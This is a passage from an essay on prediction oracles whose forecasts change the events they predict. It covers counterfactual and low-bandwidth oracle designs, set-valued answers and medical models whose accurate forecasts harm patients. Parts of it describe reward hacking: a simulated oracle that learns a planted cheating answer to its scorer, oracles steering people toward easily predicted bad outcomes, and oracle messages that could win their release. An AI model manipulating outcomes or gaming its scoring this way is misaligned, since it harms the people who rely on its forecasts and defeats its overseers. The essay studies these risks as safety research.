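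Any consequence-invariant predictor must give this answer. Heitzig's selection rule also treats *p* and 1 − *p* alike, so it doesn't favor either side. Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry of this kind by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that definition, an oracle that preferred the left would have a goal, even if a harmless one.

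The answer of 1/2 is accurate but useless. If each driver reads it and picks a side at random, two drivers who meet will have chosen different sides half the time, as they would have without the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of the reward for naming the most likely value would avoid this problem. "Left, with probability 50%" and "right, with probability 50%" earn the same reward, so the oracle can name either one, and drivers who read "left" have a focal point. But the reward doesn't determine which side the oracle names, so an oracle with a hidden preference could follow it without losing any reward. That wouldn't matter on the island, but it could matter a great deal if the tied answers were two candidates in an election.

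A coin toss would be safer. It gives neither side an advantage, and it is enough to coordinate the drivers once everyone has seen the result. Using an oracle without preferences therefore loses very little in this case.

A coin would help much less in the town, where flipping one to choose between announcing 0 and 100 would gain the residents 100 on average, half of what they could have had. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another neutral rule, which is to pick the self-consistent prediction that commits the least about the future. If we take this to mean the probability closest to 1/2, it selects 0.8 for the start-up, where a small error could send the forecast down to 0.1. To choose well in either case, someone has to consider which outcome people would prefer.

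### Three kinds of loss

In these cases, people may lose accuracy about the real world, the chance to choose between outcomes, or a shared expectation (a common belief about what everyone will do). The table below shows which of the three are missing when people read the answer of an oracle without influence.

| Question | Is the answer right after people read it? | Could another forecast lead to a better outcome? | Does the answer help people coordinate? |
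|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bridge carry the load? | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Will the intensive care patient die? | No | No | Not needed |
| Which side will people drive on? | Yes | Yes, either side would do | No |
| How many residents will join? | No | Yes | Only on staying home |

Restoring accuracy doesn't necessarily restore the other two. An oracle trained with a stop-gradient could start at 30 in the town, move to 0, and then be exactly right, but the residents would gain nothing. Perdomo makes the same point about forecasts that match outcomes on average, and adds that a forecaster who steers people can sometimes do better.

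Sometimes the best outcome requires an inaccurate forecast. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models people in groups that succeed only if enough members cooperate. If each group needs more than one cooperator, a forecast that nobody will cooperate always comes true when people trust it completely. In one example, this is the only forecast that comes true. A different forecast would lead every group to succeed, but it would be false, so no oracle of any kind could be accurate and also produce the best outcome.

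A shared expectation can be valuable even if there is only one outcome to settle on. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) studies forecasts that help people avoid crowding. It proves that, in its model of a large facility, a self-fulfilling forecast of total use exists and can lead users to an equilibrium. For example, suppose 80 people would go to a cafeteria at noon without a forecast, but 100 − *p* would go after reading a forecast of *p*. If the baseline of 80 is published, only 20 people go, so the cafeteria is nearly empty at noon and probably crowded later. A forecast of 50 would come true and spread people evenly.

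Some people would not regret losing the choice between outcomes. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) defends the widely held view that scientists should not try to bring about changes they consider desirable by using models that change people's behavior. The worry is that this is paternalistic and interferes with people's autonomy. That worry seems less serious for the town, where every resident would prefer the project to succeed, than for the start-up, where the founder and her investors may want different things.

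### What the oracle can still provide

An oracle without influence can still tell the residents a lot about the project through conditional forecasts, like those in Hudson's design. The answer to "Will the project work if 60 people join?" is yes, whether or not anyone reads it. From this and the baseline of 30, the residents can work out that they are 30 people short. An organizer could use that to decide whether a recruitment drive is worth the effort.

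The published baseline is also a public signal, because everyone who reads it knows that others have read it too. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper about prediction markets, argues that a forecast can organize people's behavior only if it becomes common knowledge and remains so for long enough. But a signal can attract more attention than its quality warrants. The paper concludes that this happened when a debate involving Joe Biden caused a jump in market prices that largely reversed.

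The residents could even use the baseline to reach the good outcome. Suppose they have a custom that everyone joins if the newspaper prints a figure above 25. When it prints 30, all 100 join and gain 200 in total, and nobody would do better by staying home. They reach this outcome because of their custom, not because the oracle chose it.

This works only if enough people know the custom and expect others to follow it. If just 50 residents follow it and the rest stay home, the project fails and the 50 lose more than the original 30 would have lost without any forecast. A published baseline can also lead people to coordinate on something nobody intended, as the investors do when they read 0.4 as a reason to hold back. So an oracle's answers can still have a large influence on people even after its incentive to influence them is removed.

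### When the loss is nil, small or large

An oracle without influence gives up nothing if the reaction function is flat, meaning that the outcome is the same whatever the oracle announces. The counterfactual answer is then the correct forecast, and Heitzig's method gives the same estimate. People also lose nothing if the baseline leads them to the best available outcome, as in the intensive care unit or in a town where 75 residents were already willing to join.

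If the forecast has only a weak effect on the event, the loss is small. Suppose no announcement can move the event's probability by more than 2 percentage points from the baseline. The published baseline is wrong by at most 2 points. Every self-consistent forecast also lies within 2 points of the baseline, and the most favorable announcement can improve on the result of publishing the baseline by at most 4 points. Even a difference this small could matter if the event were a war.

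The loss can also be small if people have another way to coordinate. For example, drivers can toss a coin or pass a law. A credible deposit guarantee already gives people a reason to leave their money in the bank, so a forecast that there will be no bank run would add little.

The largest losses occur when people trust the forecast, the stable outcomes differ greatly in value, the baseline leads toward a bad one, and nobody else can coordinate people. The town meets all these conditions if it has no organizer, no custom and no donor to guarantee the project.

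Accuracy may also suffer as people come to depend on oracles. Suppose a town has consulted its oracle about every project for years. If an answer failed to appear, residents might hesitate or turn to another forecaster. The baseline would then describe how they behave without their usual guidance, which could be very different from how they behave on an ordinary day.

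## Would an oracle free to shape events choose good outcomes?

When the newspaper prints the counterfactual oracle's answer of 30, the town's residents end up 200 worse off than if it had printed "100 will join". How much they lose by using this oracle depends on what the oracle they could have asked instead would have announced. If it would have announced 0, they lose nothing. If it would have announced 100 with probability π and 0 otherwise, they lose 200π on average.

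The obvious alternative is an oracle that is rewarded for the accuracy of answers people read, and so can benefit from its own influence. The table shows what would happen in three of the earlier examples if such an oracle maximized its expected Brier score.

| What people care about | After the counterfactual answer | After the best-scoring forecast | Best result any forecast can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
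| The town's total gain | 0 | 0 or 200 | 200 |
| The start-up's chance of success | 31% | 5% or 95% | 95% |
| The intensive care patient's chance of survival | 80% | 10% | 80% |

In the town example, forecasts of certain failure and certain success both earn a perfect score. In the start-up example, announcing certain success makes the chance of success 95%, and announcing certain failure makes it 5%. These two forecasts also tie, at 0.95 each, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the one that helps the founder.

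If a coin toss settled these ties, the oracle would do better on average than the counterfactual one, with a gain of 100 in the town and a 50% chance of success for the start-up. But nothing in the reward makes the oracle choose at random, and a slight change in how investors react would break the start-up's tie one way or the other. The hospital case has no tie, because the best-scoring forecast leads doctors to withhold the care that would probably have saved the patient. Removing the incentive to influence events prevents that harm and has no downside there.

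### Four oracles and one curve

In 2019 Armstrong compared four designs in a simulation. At each step an oracle announces a number *x* between −5 and 5, and then an outcome *y* appears that depends partly on *x*. The oracle's loss is (*x* − *y*)². The average outcome is

- *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 2 if *x* is at most −1,
- *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1 if *x* is between −1 and 1,
- *f*(*x*) = −*x*²/2 + 19*x*/6 − 2/3 if *x* is at least 1.

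The self-consistent forecasts are −2 and 4. Repeated corrections lead away from −2, where the curve's slope is 2, and toward 4, where it is about −0.83. Outcomes also vary around their average, and some forecasts lead to more predictable outcomes than others. The standard deviation is 0 for forecasts below −2.5, 1 for forecasts from −2.5 to 1, and equal to the forecast above 1. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where a forecast always earns a perfect score, to represent an output that hacks the scoring system or tricks the people running it.

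One oracle doesn't account for its own influence. It starts with a random number, then keeps announcing the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of runs it ended at 4, and in the rest it hit the lower limit of −5 and stayed there. These shares are about what we would expect from the curve, since three-tenths of the possible starting points are below −2. Its loss was higher where it converged than while it was still learning.

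Two of the oracles do take their influence into account. They spend the first 1,000 steps trying out the allowed answers, then repeat whichever had the lowest average loss. With only the 11 whole numbers to choose from, the oracle picked −2 in 50.3% of 1,000 runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both answers have an expected loss of 1. A forecast of −2 is right on average, but the outcome varies randomly, while −3 always produces exactly −4. When Armstrong allowed 101 answers, spaced a tenth apart, the oracle found −2.5, the best legitimate answer, with a loss of 0.25. But it also found the cheating answer and repeated that one for the rest of the run.

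The counterfactual oracle learns only from the tenth of steps in which its answer is erased. Erasure replaces the answer with 0, which leads to an average outcome of 1, so the oracle settles on the answer 1. When that answer is not erased, the average outcome is *f*(1) = 2.

| Oracle | Final answer | Average outcome when announced | Expected squared error when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 16 |
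| | −5 (30.7%) | −8 | 9 |
| 11 allowed answers | −2 (50.3%) | −2 | 1 |
| | −3 (49.7%) | −4 | 1 |
| 101 allowed answers | 2.5 | Planted cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The counterfactual oracle's answer is wrong once announced, but its expected error is still much smaller than that of the self-consistent forecast of 4, because announcing 4 makes the outcome vary so much.

The simulation doesn't define high outcomes as good or bad. Suppose *y* is a company's profit. Across all runs, the oracle unaware of its influence produces an average profit of about 0.3, the oracle with 11 answers a loss of about 3, and the counterfactual oracle a profit of 2. If *y* is instead the number of people who fall ill, relative to a normal year, the oracle with 11 answers does best. That oracle steers toward low numbers in both cases because Armstrong made low outcomes easier to predict.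 The curve is invented, so we can't infer from these results how often accuracy and welfare conflict, but they show that an oracle can pursue accuracy successfully without any tendency toward good outcomes.

### Can an accurate forecast be arbitrarily bad?

Armstrong has also argued that there is no limit to how bad the outcome of a self-consistent forecast can be. Suppose a donor has written your charity a check for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount, and then writes a new check for £1 less than you predict. The only accurate prediction is zero, which leaves you with nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

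Neither result depends on the amount of the original check or the size of the adjustment. If the donor subtracted only a penny, zero would still be the only accurate prediction. If the donor could also fine you, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. A tiny reaction to each forecast can therefore put the self-consistent forecast as far from the no-forecast baseline as the range allows.

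Accepting forecasts that are only roughly right doesn't help. If we allow an error of £1, every prediction from zero to £2,000,000 is acceptable. Their average happens to equal the amount of the original check, but it would be the same whatever that amount had been.

Armstrong concedes that the donor example is contrived. People usually have firmer reasons for what they give, and real self-fulfilling forecasts tend to occur when events are already finely balanced, so the forecast only nudges them. This is a good reason to expect ordinary forecasts to have modest effects, but it applies less to forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it. If the answer is $10 million, the owner may cancel every safe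 project and put all the money into the one gamble that could earn that much. Either forecast could come true, although neither is close to what the company would have earned without it.

In Armstrong's most extreme case, the digits of the predicted profit spell out an instruction to build a superintelligent AI, which then makes the prediction come true. An oracle could give this answer without bad intentions if it searched widely enough for self-fulfilling predictions. A simple system that has only made ordinary stock market predictions is unlikely to find such an answer. Armstrong worries more about gradual learning, in which an oracle finds that small manipulations improve its accuracy and moves on to larger ones.

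### What the best-scoring forecast looks like

The donor's charity could at least rely on an honest forecast, but an oracle that maximizes its score usually won't give one. Under the Brier score, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can maximize the score only if it is 1/2 or the reaction function is flat there. Otherwise the oracle can score higher by moving its forecast slightly up or down.

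Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth scoring rules. If we draw a reaction function at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent with probability zero. The theorem excludes forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover the town's two perfect forecasts.

In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent one, compared with 0.10 from the probabilities that actually resulted. The second distance is smaller because the oracle can move the outcome along with its forecast. It can therefore be nearly accurate and still cause a very different outcome. They construct a family of reaction functions to prove this, and one of them is

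*f*(*p*) = 0.024 + 0.97*p* for *p* up to 0.8, and 0.8 above that.

Suppose this gives the chance that a hospital's fundraising appeal will reach its target. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, with an expected Brier score of 0.84. But if the oracle announces that the appeal has no chance, donors stay away, the chance of success falls to 2.4%, and the expected score rises to 0.976, the highest available. Someone who checked the oracle's record would find it off by only 2.4 percentage points, and would probably not suspect that an honest forecast would have given the appeal an 80% chance. For any strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions make this gap almost as large as it can be.

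Strictly proper rules favor the highest or the lowest of several self-consistent forecasts on a yes-or-no question, because any forecast between two others scores lower than at least one of them. The Brier score treats 0.1 and 0.9 alike, but some proper rules give higher scores to confident forecasts of "yes" than to confident forecasts of "no". A designer who knew that success was the better outcome could use such a rule to make the oracle prefer 0.9 for the start-up. This would give the oracle a goal, and the designer would have to decide which answer was better for every question.

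Other rules are instead designed to remove the incentive to manipulate events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that does this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. But an expert with no reason to manipulate events also has no reason to bring about the better of two outcomes.

Hudson and Treutlein argue that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable futures may be those in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. This is speculation about very powerful systems, and an oracle that could change only a few investors' minds would pose no such danger. But the reasoning extends the fundraising example, where failure is easier to predict than success.

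### When learning to be accurate leads to failure

António Góis and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study what happens when a predictor keeps learning from how people respond to its predictions. In their game, everyone starts with 1 unit of money and can pay 0.2 to cooperate. Unless enough people cooperate, there is a 40% chance that a disaster wipes out everyone's starting money. The game could represent people who must act together to contain a pandemic or prevent dangerous climate change.

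Suppose 100 people play and at least 50 have to cooperate. If nobody does, they keep 60 in total on average, compared with 90 if exactly 50 do. One person's choice decides whether the group reaches 50 only if exactly 49 others cooperate. In that case, giving up 0.2 prevents an expected loss of 0.4, but in every other case the 0.2 is wasted.

The predictor announces which people will cooperate, everyone believes it completely, and each person makes the best choice given the forecast. The next forecast simply copies what people just did. Three things can happen:

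- If the forecast names exactly 50 people, each of them sees that their contribution is needed. They cooperate, nobody else does, and the forecast comes true.
- If it names 49, each of the 51 others expects to make the difference. Those 51 cooperate and the original 49 don't. The next forecast names the 51, so nobody is needed any longer and nobody cooperates.
- If it names any other number, nobody cooperates.

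From then on, the predictor always correctly forecasts that nobody will cooperate. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number of cooperators from 0 to 100, the probability of this outcome is 100/101, or about 99%. Góis and colleagues prove that in large groups generally, if success takes more than one cooperator, the probability of ending with no cooperation is at least 1 minus an amount that shrinks in proportion as the group grows. The process settles within two steps.

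The town would do better under the same kind of learning. A person who joins there gains whenever the project works, even if it would have worked without them, so any first forecast well above 60 leads to 100. Good outcomes are harder to reach in the game because people benefit from success even if they contribute nothing.

They also ran simulations with 20 people in an irregular network, where each person's group was that person and their neighbors. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and people trusted the predictor more or less depending on its record. A neural network trained to be accurate led to very little cooperation unless the required share of cooperators was as low as 20% or 30%. The training ignored the predictor's effect on people, but accounting for this effect made no real difference because the objective was still accuracy.

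### Accurate medical models that harm patients

In a more familiar example, from medicine, the predictor is an ordinary statistical model with no goals. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and treats only patients with good forecasts, who are the ones with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who would have benefited most.

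This could escape notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets treatment, 60 of those with slow-growing tumors and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. After the hospital adopts the model, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumors survive. A common measure of a medical model is the probability that it gives a random survivor a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The 20 additional deaths raise this measure from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better at telling patients apart.

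Comparing the predicted probabilities with actual survival rates would reveal a change, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20% and doctors will continue to withhold treatment. The forecast will then be self-consistent, but patients will do worse than under the original policy.

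Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not improved any treatment decisions. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they change only treatments that make no difference. A model that saves lives can therefore seem to have stopped working, and a hospital that judges it by accuracy might withdraw it.

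Their results use no patient data and cover a simple case in which the model relies on one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of this case, models could be harmful even when treatment effects were not extreme, and some harmful models improved by more than 0.1 on the measure of discrimination. They argue that the most reliable test is to give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

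*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a hospital denies patients a machine that takes over the work of their lungs if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machine improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital may never find out, because it no longer uses the machine on them.

### Forecasts that aim at welfare

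All these failures come from predictors that pursue accuracy. An oracle that pursued good outcomes directly would instead choose the forecast *p* that maximizes *W*(*f*(*p*)), where *W* measures how good an outcome is for people. The forecast affects this quantity only through people's reactions, so a small increase in *p* changes it at the rate *f*′(*p*)*W*′(*f*(*p*)). A stop-gradient would set this whole rate to zero, leaving the oracle nothing to learn from. An oracle that aims at welfare therefore has to choose forecasts for their effect on people, which the no-influence designs forbid.

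Góis and colleagues trained such a predictor in their network game. It led to more cooperation than the one trained for accuracy at most thresholds, but its forecasts were less accurate. They then trained predictors for both goals at once to map the trade-offs between them.

Trust makes the problem harder. In the model, people weigh the forecast against their own belief that each neighbor has an 80% chance of cooperating, and they give more weight to whichever fit the last round better. Suppose someone with two neighbors starts with 50% trust in the predictor. Trust rises to about 61% if the predictor correctly says that both neighbors are certain to cooperate, but to about 96% if it correctly says that neither will, because the person thought that outcome was very unlikely.

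This can lead a well-meaning predictor to cause failure on purpose. Consider three people in a row, where each person's group needs at least two-thirds of its members to cooperate. The people at the ends each need the middle person's help, but the middle person's group succeeds without that help if both end people cooperate. If the predictor forecast that everyone would cooperate, the middle person would not need to, and the forecast would prove false. To get all three to cooperate, the predictor has to understate the chance that one of the end people will cooperate, which gradually makes the middle person trust the predictor less. For some settings of the game, the best policy is to announce occasionally that nobody will cooperate. All three groups then fail, but the predictor regains enough trust to make them all succeed for at least the next two rounds.

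The paper rejects deliberately false predictions as unethical, but argues that a predictor that cares only about accuracy isn't neutral either. We could require the oracle to choose only among self-consistent forecasts. How much worse the outcome would be depends on the case. If high outcomes are good on Armstrong's curve, the best honest forecast produces 4, while a false forecast of about 3.2 would produce about 4.35. In the row of three people, everyone still faces the disaster risk if the oracle is honest.

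The predictor in these experiments also had advantages that a real one would lack. It had access to people's decision rule, including how they update their trust, and could calculate how each change in a forecast would alter their behavior. When the researchers removed its information about how forecasts affect trust, cooperation rose to about 0.4 during training, then fell to about 0.1 and did not recover. The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as a good outcome by defining everyone's payoffs. Real people may disagree about which outcomes are good, or may care about how they come about.

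Another obstacle was that one type of neural network tested had to give the same forecast for any two people in identical positions. It could not promote cooperation, because sometimes one of them has to cooperate and the other doesn't. An oracle that favors neither side of the road fails to coordinate drivers for the same reason.

An oracle would need to know much more in some cases than in others. In the town, it would only need to know that the residents prefer success and will believe a forecast of 100. To help the start-up, it would also need to know where the tipping point is, how investors would react to a figure they have never seen, and whether their money would do more good elsewhere.

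## Can an oracle with limited influence keep the benefit?

An oracle designed only to be accurate may choose a prediction that leads to a bad outcome, and one designed to bring about good outcomes has to know what people want and how they will react. Designers could instead let people read every answer but limit how much the oracle can choose what happens. They could restrict what it may say, or fix in advance the rule for choosing an answer when several would come true if given.

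### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the answers their low-bandwidth oracle can give. Before anyone asks it a question, its operators list the permitted answers and check that none could lead people to release the oracle. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more open questions, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. A list protects people only if someone has checked its answers. In Armstrong's simulation, the oracle with 11 permitted answers never gave the planted cheating answer, but only because that answer wasn't one of the 11.

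The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose an investor lists 20 companies and wants to know whose shares will do best next week. If the company the oracle names finishes in place *r*, the reward is (20 − *r*)/19, which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The oracle receives this reward after the investor reads the answer and acts on it, so unlike a counterfactual oracle, it can learn from every question.

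The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, because a series of harmless answers could have a harmful effect. In the random walk example, an oracle limited to announcing 25% or 75% could still move the marker to 10 in about 20 turns. An oracle that considers one turn at a time has no reason to do this, since both forecasts earn the same score wherever the marker is.

Using several oracles creates a similar risk. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. The two halves could form a dangerous 10-bit message that nobody had checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can score the first oracle's half and shut that oracle down before they consult the next one.

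The design can also answer some questions that are hard to score. To find out which research project to support, a funder can pay for the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The oracle's influence is useful here because its advice gets a project funded. The funder's verdict can be entirely subjective, but it would be wise to hide the oracle's choice from the judges, because their expectations might favor that project, as the teachers' seem to have favored the "bloomers".

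### Which questions pass the test?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's test is whether a question is "top answer preserving". If *R*(*o*) is the reward for answer *o*, the condition is

arg max 𝔼(*R*(*o*) | no answer) = arg max 𝔼(*R*(*o*)).

The left side is the answer that would fit best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the one that earns the most when people read it. If they match, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle with the same list.

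Suppose the town's oracle may answer only "0" or "100", and it loses points equal to its squared error. If it stays silent, 30 residents join, so "0" would be off by 30 and "100" by 70, which makes "0" the better answer. But if people read the answer, whichever one the oracle gives will be exactly right. The question therefore fails the test, and an oracle that answered it anyway could choose either outcome.

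The residents would end up with a total gain of 0 or 200. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 30 also leaves them with 0, so in this town the short list can only help. But a short list limits how many outcomes the oracle can bring about, not how bad they are, so it could do harm elsewhere. In the town where 75 residents would join without a forecast, the total gain is 150 if the oracle is silent but 0 if it answers "0". For Diamond and Dybvig's bank, a list of "run" and "no run" includes an answer that reduces the depositors' total from 150 to 60.

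The test still allows some useful influence. If 75 residents would join regardless of what the oracle announced, "100" would be the best answer whether or not the oracle announced it, and announcing it would bring in the other 25. The oracle could also help drivers choose a side of the road. "Left" and "right" are equally good answers before and after the announcement, so the question meets the formal condition, and naming either side gives the drivers a focal point. But the test excludes every question where the oracle would have to turn a likely failure into a success.

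The town's operators could remove "0" from the list. The oracle would then always answer "100", even for a hopeless project, so residents would learn to ignore it. The operators could also permit a blank answer with a small fixed penalty, so that the oracle would answer "100" only if it expected this to come true. That would work in the town, but the people who wrote the list would have chosen the outcome.

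### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig restricts the choice of answer in a different way. For the start-up, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all come true, so an oracle that has to give one number needs another rule to choose between them, such as picking the highest or the first one a search finds. Heitzig worries that the oracle could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses.

Heitzig's solution lets the oracle report a set of probabilities. The reaction function then has to cover sets too, so *f*(*C*) is the probability of success after people read the set *C*. The set {0.4} contains a single forecast, and *f*({0.4}) is 0.31, as before. The empty set ∅ stands for no answer, so *f*(∅) is the baseline of 0.40.

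We could simply require the resulting probability to lie somewhere in the announced set. But the answer "between 0 and 1" always satisfies this, so the requirement is too weak. Heitzig asks for strong self-consistency, which means that

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

To check this, we take every part of the answer, from none of it to all of it, and work out the probability that would result if people read only that part. The set *C* must contain exactly these probabilities. The answer therefore remains correct even if people notice only part of it, and the oracle can't add probabilities that no part of it would produce.

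The intensive care unit, where no single forecast is right, is a simple example. Suppose the hospital withholds the extra care if there is no forecast. The set {20%, 90%} then passes the test:

| What the hospital reads | Risk of death that results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| "20%" | 90% |
| "90%" | 20% |
| "20% or 90%" | 20% or 90%, depending on how the hospital interprets it |

The answer "20% or 90%" is correct, but it doesn't determine whether the patient gets the care. A hospital that prepares for the higher risk provides the care, while one that averages the two figures gets 55%, below its 70% threshold, and withholds it.

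### Why a smallest answer always exists

There may be several strongly self-consistent sets, so Heitzig's rule selects the smallest, which lies inside all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists. Let *F*(*C*) be the set of reactions to all the parts of *C*. Enlarging *C* keeps its old parts and adds new ones, so *F*(*C*) never shrinks. By the theorem, any operation with this property has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged.

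Call a set "sealed" if it contains the reactions to all its parts. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Let *M* be the set of probabilities that all sealed sets have in common. Any part of *M* is also a part of every sealed set, so the reaction to it lies in every sealed set and therefore in *M*. Thus *M* is sealed, and it is the smallest sealed set. The set *F*(*M*) lies inside *M* and is also sealed, so it must equal *M*.

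This argument doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous, so the method works for the hospital. The answer is never empty because it always contains the baseline. If announcements don't affect the outcome, the answer is a single number, the ordinary forecast.

If reactions are continuous, an oracle can build up the answer from nothing. It first adds the baseline, then repeatedly adds the reactions to every part of what it has so far, along with any limits that the results approach. This process may never end, so Heitzig also describes a version that rounds. If the answer is an interval and the oracle rounds its ends outward to whole percentages, each step must widen the interval by at least one percentage point, so the search stops after at most 100 such steps. The rounded answer always contains the exact one, so rounding never makes the answer too precise.

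### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The method gives a particularly simple result if the oracle may report only intervals, which Heitzig proves under two conditions. First, the reaction to a single forecast must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce an outcome outside the range of outcomes that its individual values would produce, a condition Heitzig calls "no overshoot".

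Under these conditions, the smallest answer is the interval from the baseline to the equilibrium that people would reach by repeatedly correcting the forecast from there. For the start-up, the corrections lower the forecast from 0.40 to 0.1, so the answer is "between 10% and 40%". The corrections all go in the same direction and can't pass a self-consistent forecast, so the interval never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. In the town, the same procedure gives "between 0 and 30 will join", and nobody joins.

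Extending the interval to the nearest stable equilibrium instead does not always work. If the start-up's baseline were 0.6, that equilibrium would be 0.9. But the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 is not self-consistent, because announcing 0.6 alone leads to 0.54, which is outside the interval. Repeated corrections from 0.6 also lead down to 0.1, since 0.6 is below the tipping point of 0.8.

Heitzig's rule gives very different answers on either side of that tipping point. A baseline of 0.79 gives an answer of 0.10 to 0.79, while 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90. A small error in estimating the baseline could therefore determine whether the founder reads an encouraging or a discouraging answer.

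When people do the opposite of what they read, the oracle's answer can be a very wide interval. Suppose a traffic jam has a probability of 0.6 if there is no forecast, and drivers avoid the road as eagerly as in the earlier example. The smallest interval is then 0 to 1, which gives drivers no information, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been accurate. In the cafeteria example, the answer is "between 20 and 80 people". If people respond to the middle of this range, 50 go at noon, the same even spread that a forecast of 50 would have produced, so the set-valued answer keeps the whole benefit in this case.

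### Two answers for the start-up

Heitzig also works out the start-up example without requiring an interval. The calculation assumes that people react to the middle of the announced range, *m*, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result toward 0.4. If *w* is the width of the range and *g*(*m*) is the reaction to *m* as a single forecast, then

*f*(*C*) = (1 − 0.6*w*) *g*(*m*) + 0.6*w* × 0.4.

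Heitzig made up this formula for illustration.

The smallest answer covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40, so it contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The set has gaps because the definition does not require it to include every value between two of its members. Such an answer would be awkward to publish, which is one reason to prefer intervals.

An even-handed variant of the rule includes the better outcomes by selecting the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the start-up, this set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. The oracle's designers, not the oracle, choose between the two rules. Heitzig presents this as a modeling decision between saying as little as possible and treating all the equilibria alike.

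The effect of these answers depends on how readers interpret a range. The next table gives the start-up's chance of success for four kinds of reader. If the oracle says nothing, the chance is 40%.

| What people read | They go by the lowest figure | They go by the middle | They go by the highest figure | Heitzig's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10% to 40%" | 10% | 18% | 31% | 22% |
| "10% to 90%" | 10% | 42% | 90% | 41% |

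The narrow answer makes things worse for all readers who satisfy the no-overshoot condition than if the oracle said nothing. Even its highest figure, 40%, leads to a 31% chance when announced alone, so none of these readers can do better than 31%. The answer also omits that a 90% chance is possible.

The wide answer does reveal this, but under Heitzig's formula it raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point compared with silence. A single forecast of 0.9 would raise it by 50 points. The wide answer could work as well as that forecast if everyone went by the highest figure, but the oracle would give the same answer if they went by the lowest, so the outcome depends on how optimistic or cautious the readers are.

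This is a serious weakness in a coordination game, because people also have to guess how others will interpret the range. In the town, the even-handed answer is "between 0 and 100 will join". Suppose the residents treat every number in that range as equally likely. The project then seems to have a 41% chance of reaching 60 joiners, so joining seems worth about 0.22 on average, and everyone joins. If the project needed 70 joiners, its chance would seem to be 31%, so joining would look like a small loss and nobody would join. A forecast of 100 would come true in both cases, so the difference comes from how the residents turn the range into probabilities.

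Some evidence suggests that wide ranges make cooperation harder. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied groups that had to act together to avoid a catastrophe. Theory predicted that groups would succeed if they knew roughly where the threshold lay and fail if they knew it only as a wide range. In the laboratory, cooperation did collapse when the range was wide. This is only an analogy, because those players were unsure how much effort they needed, whereas readers of Heitzig's wide answer are unsure what other people will do.

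### How to score an answer that is a set

Proper scoring rules were designed for single probabilities, and extending them to sets of probabilities is difficult. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%. Each possible report has a range of expected scores, and one report may be better than another if the chance is 60% but worse if it is 80%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for such a forecaster without some input from the person who will use the forecast.

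In the proposed solution, the user tells the forecaster how they will turn the set into a decision, for example by averaging the probabilities or preparing for the worst. To stop the forecaster from tailoring the report to a known method, the user chooses the method at random and reveals only the odds of each in advance. This would also address part of the hospital's problem, since the forecaster would know something about how the hospital interprets "20% or 90%".

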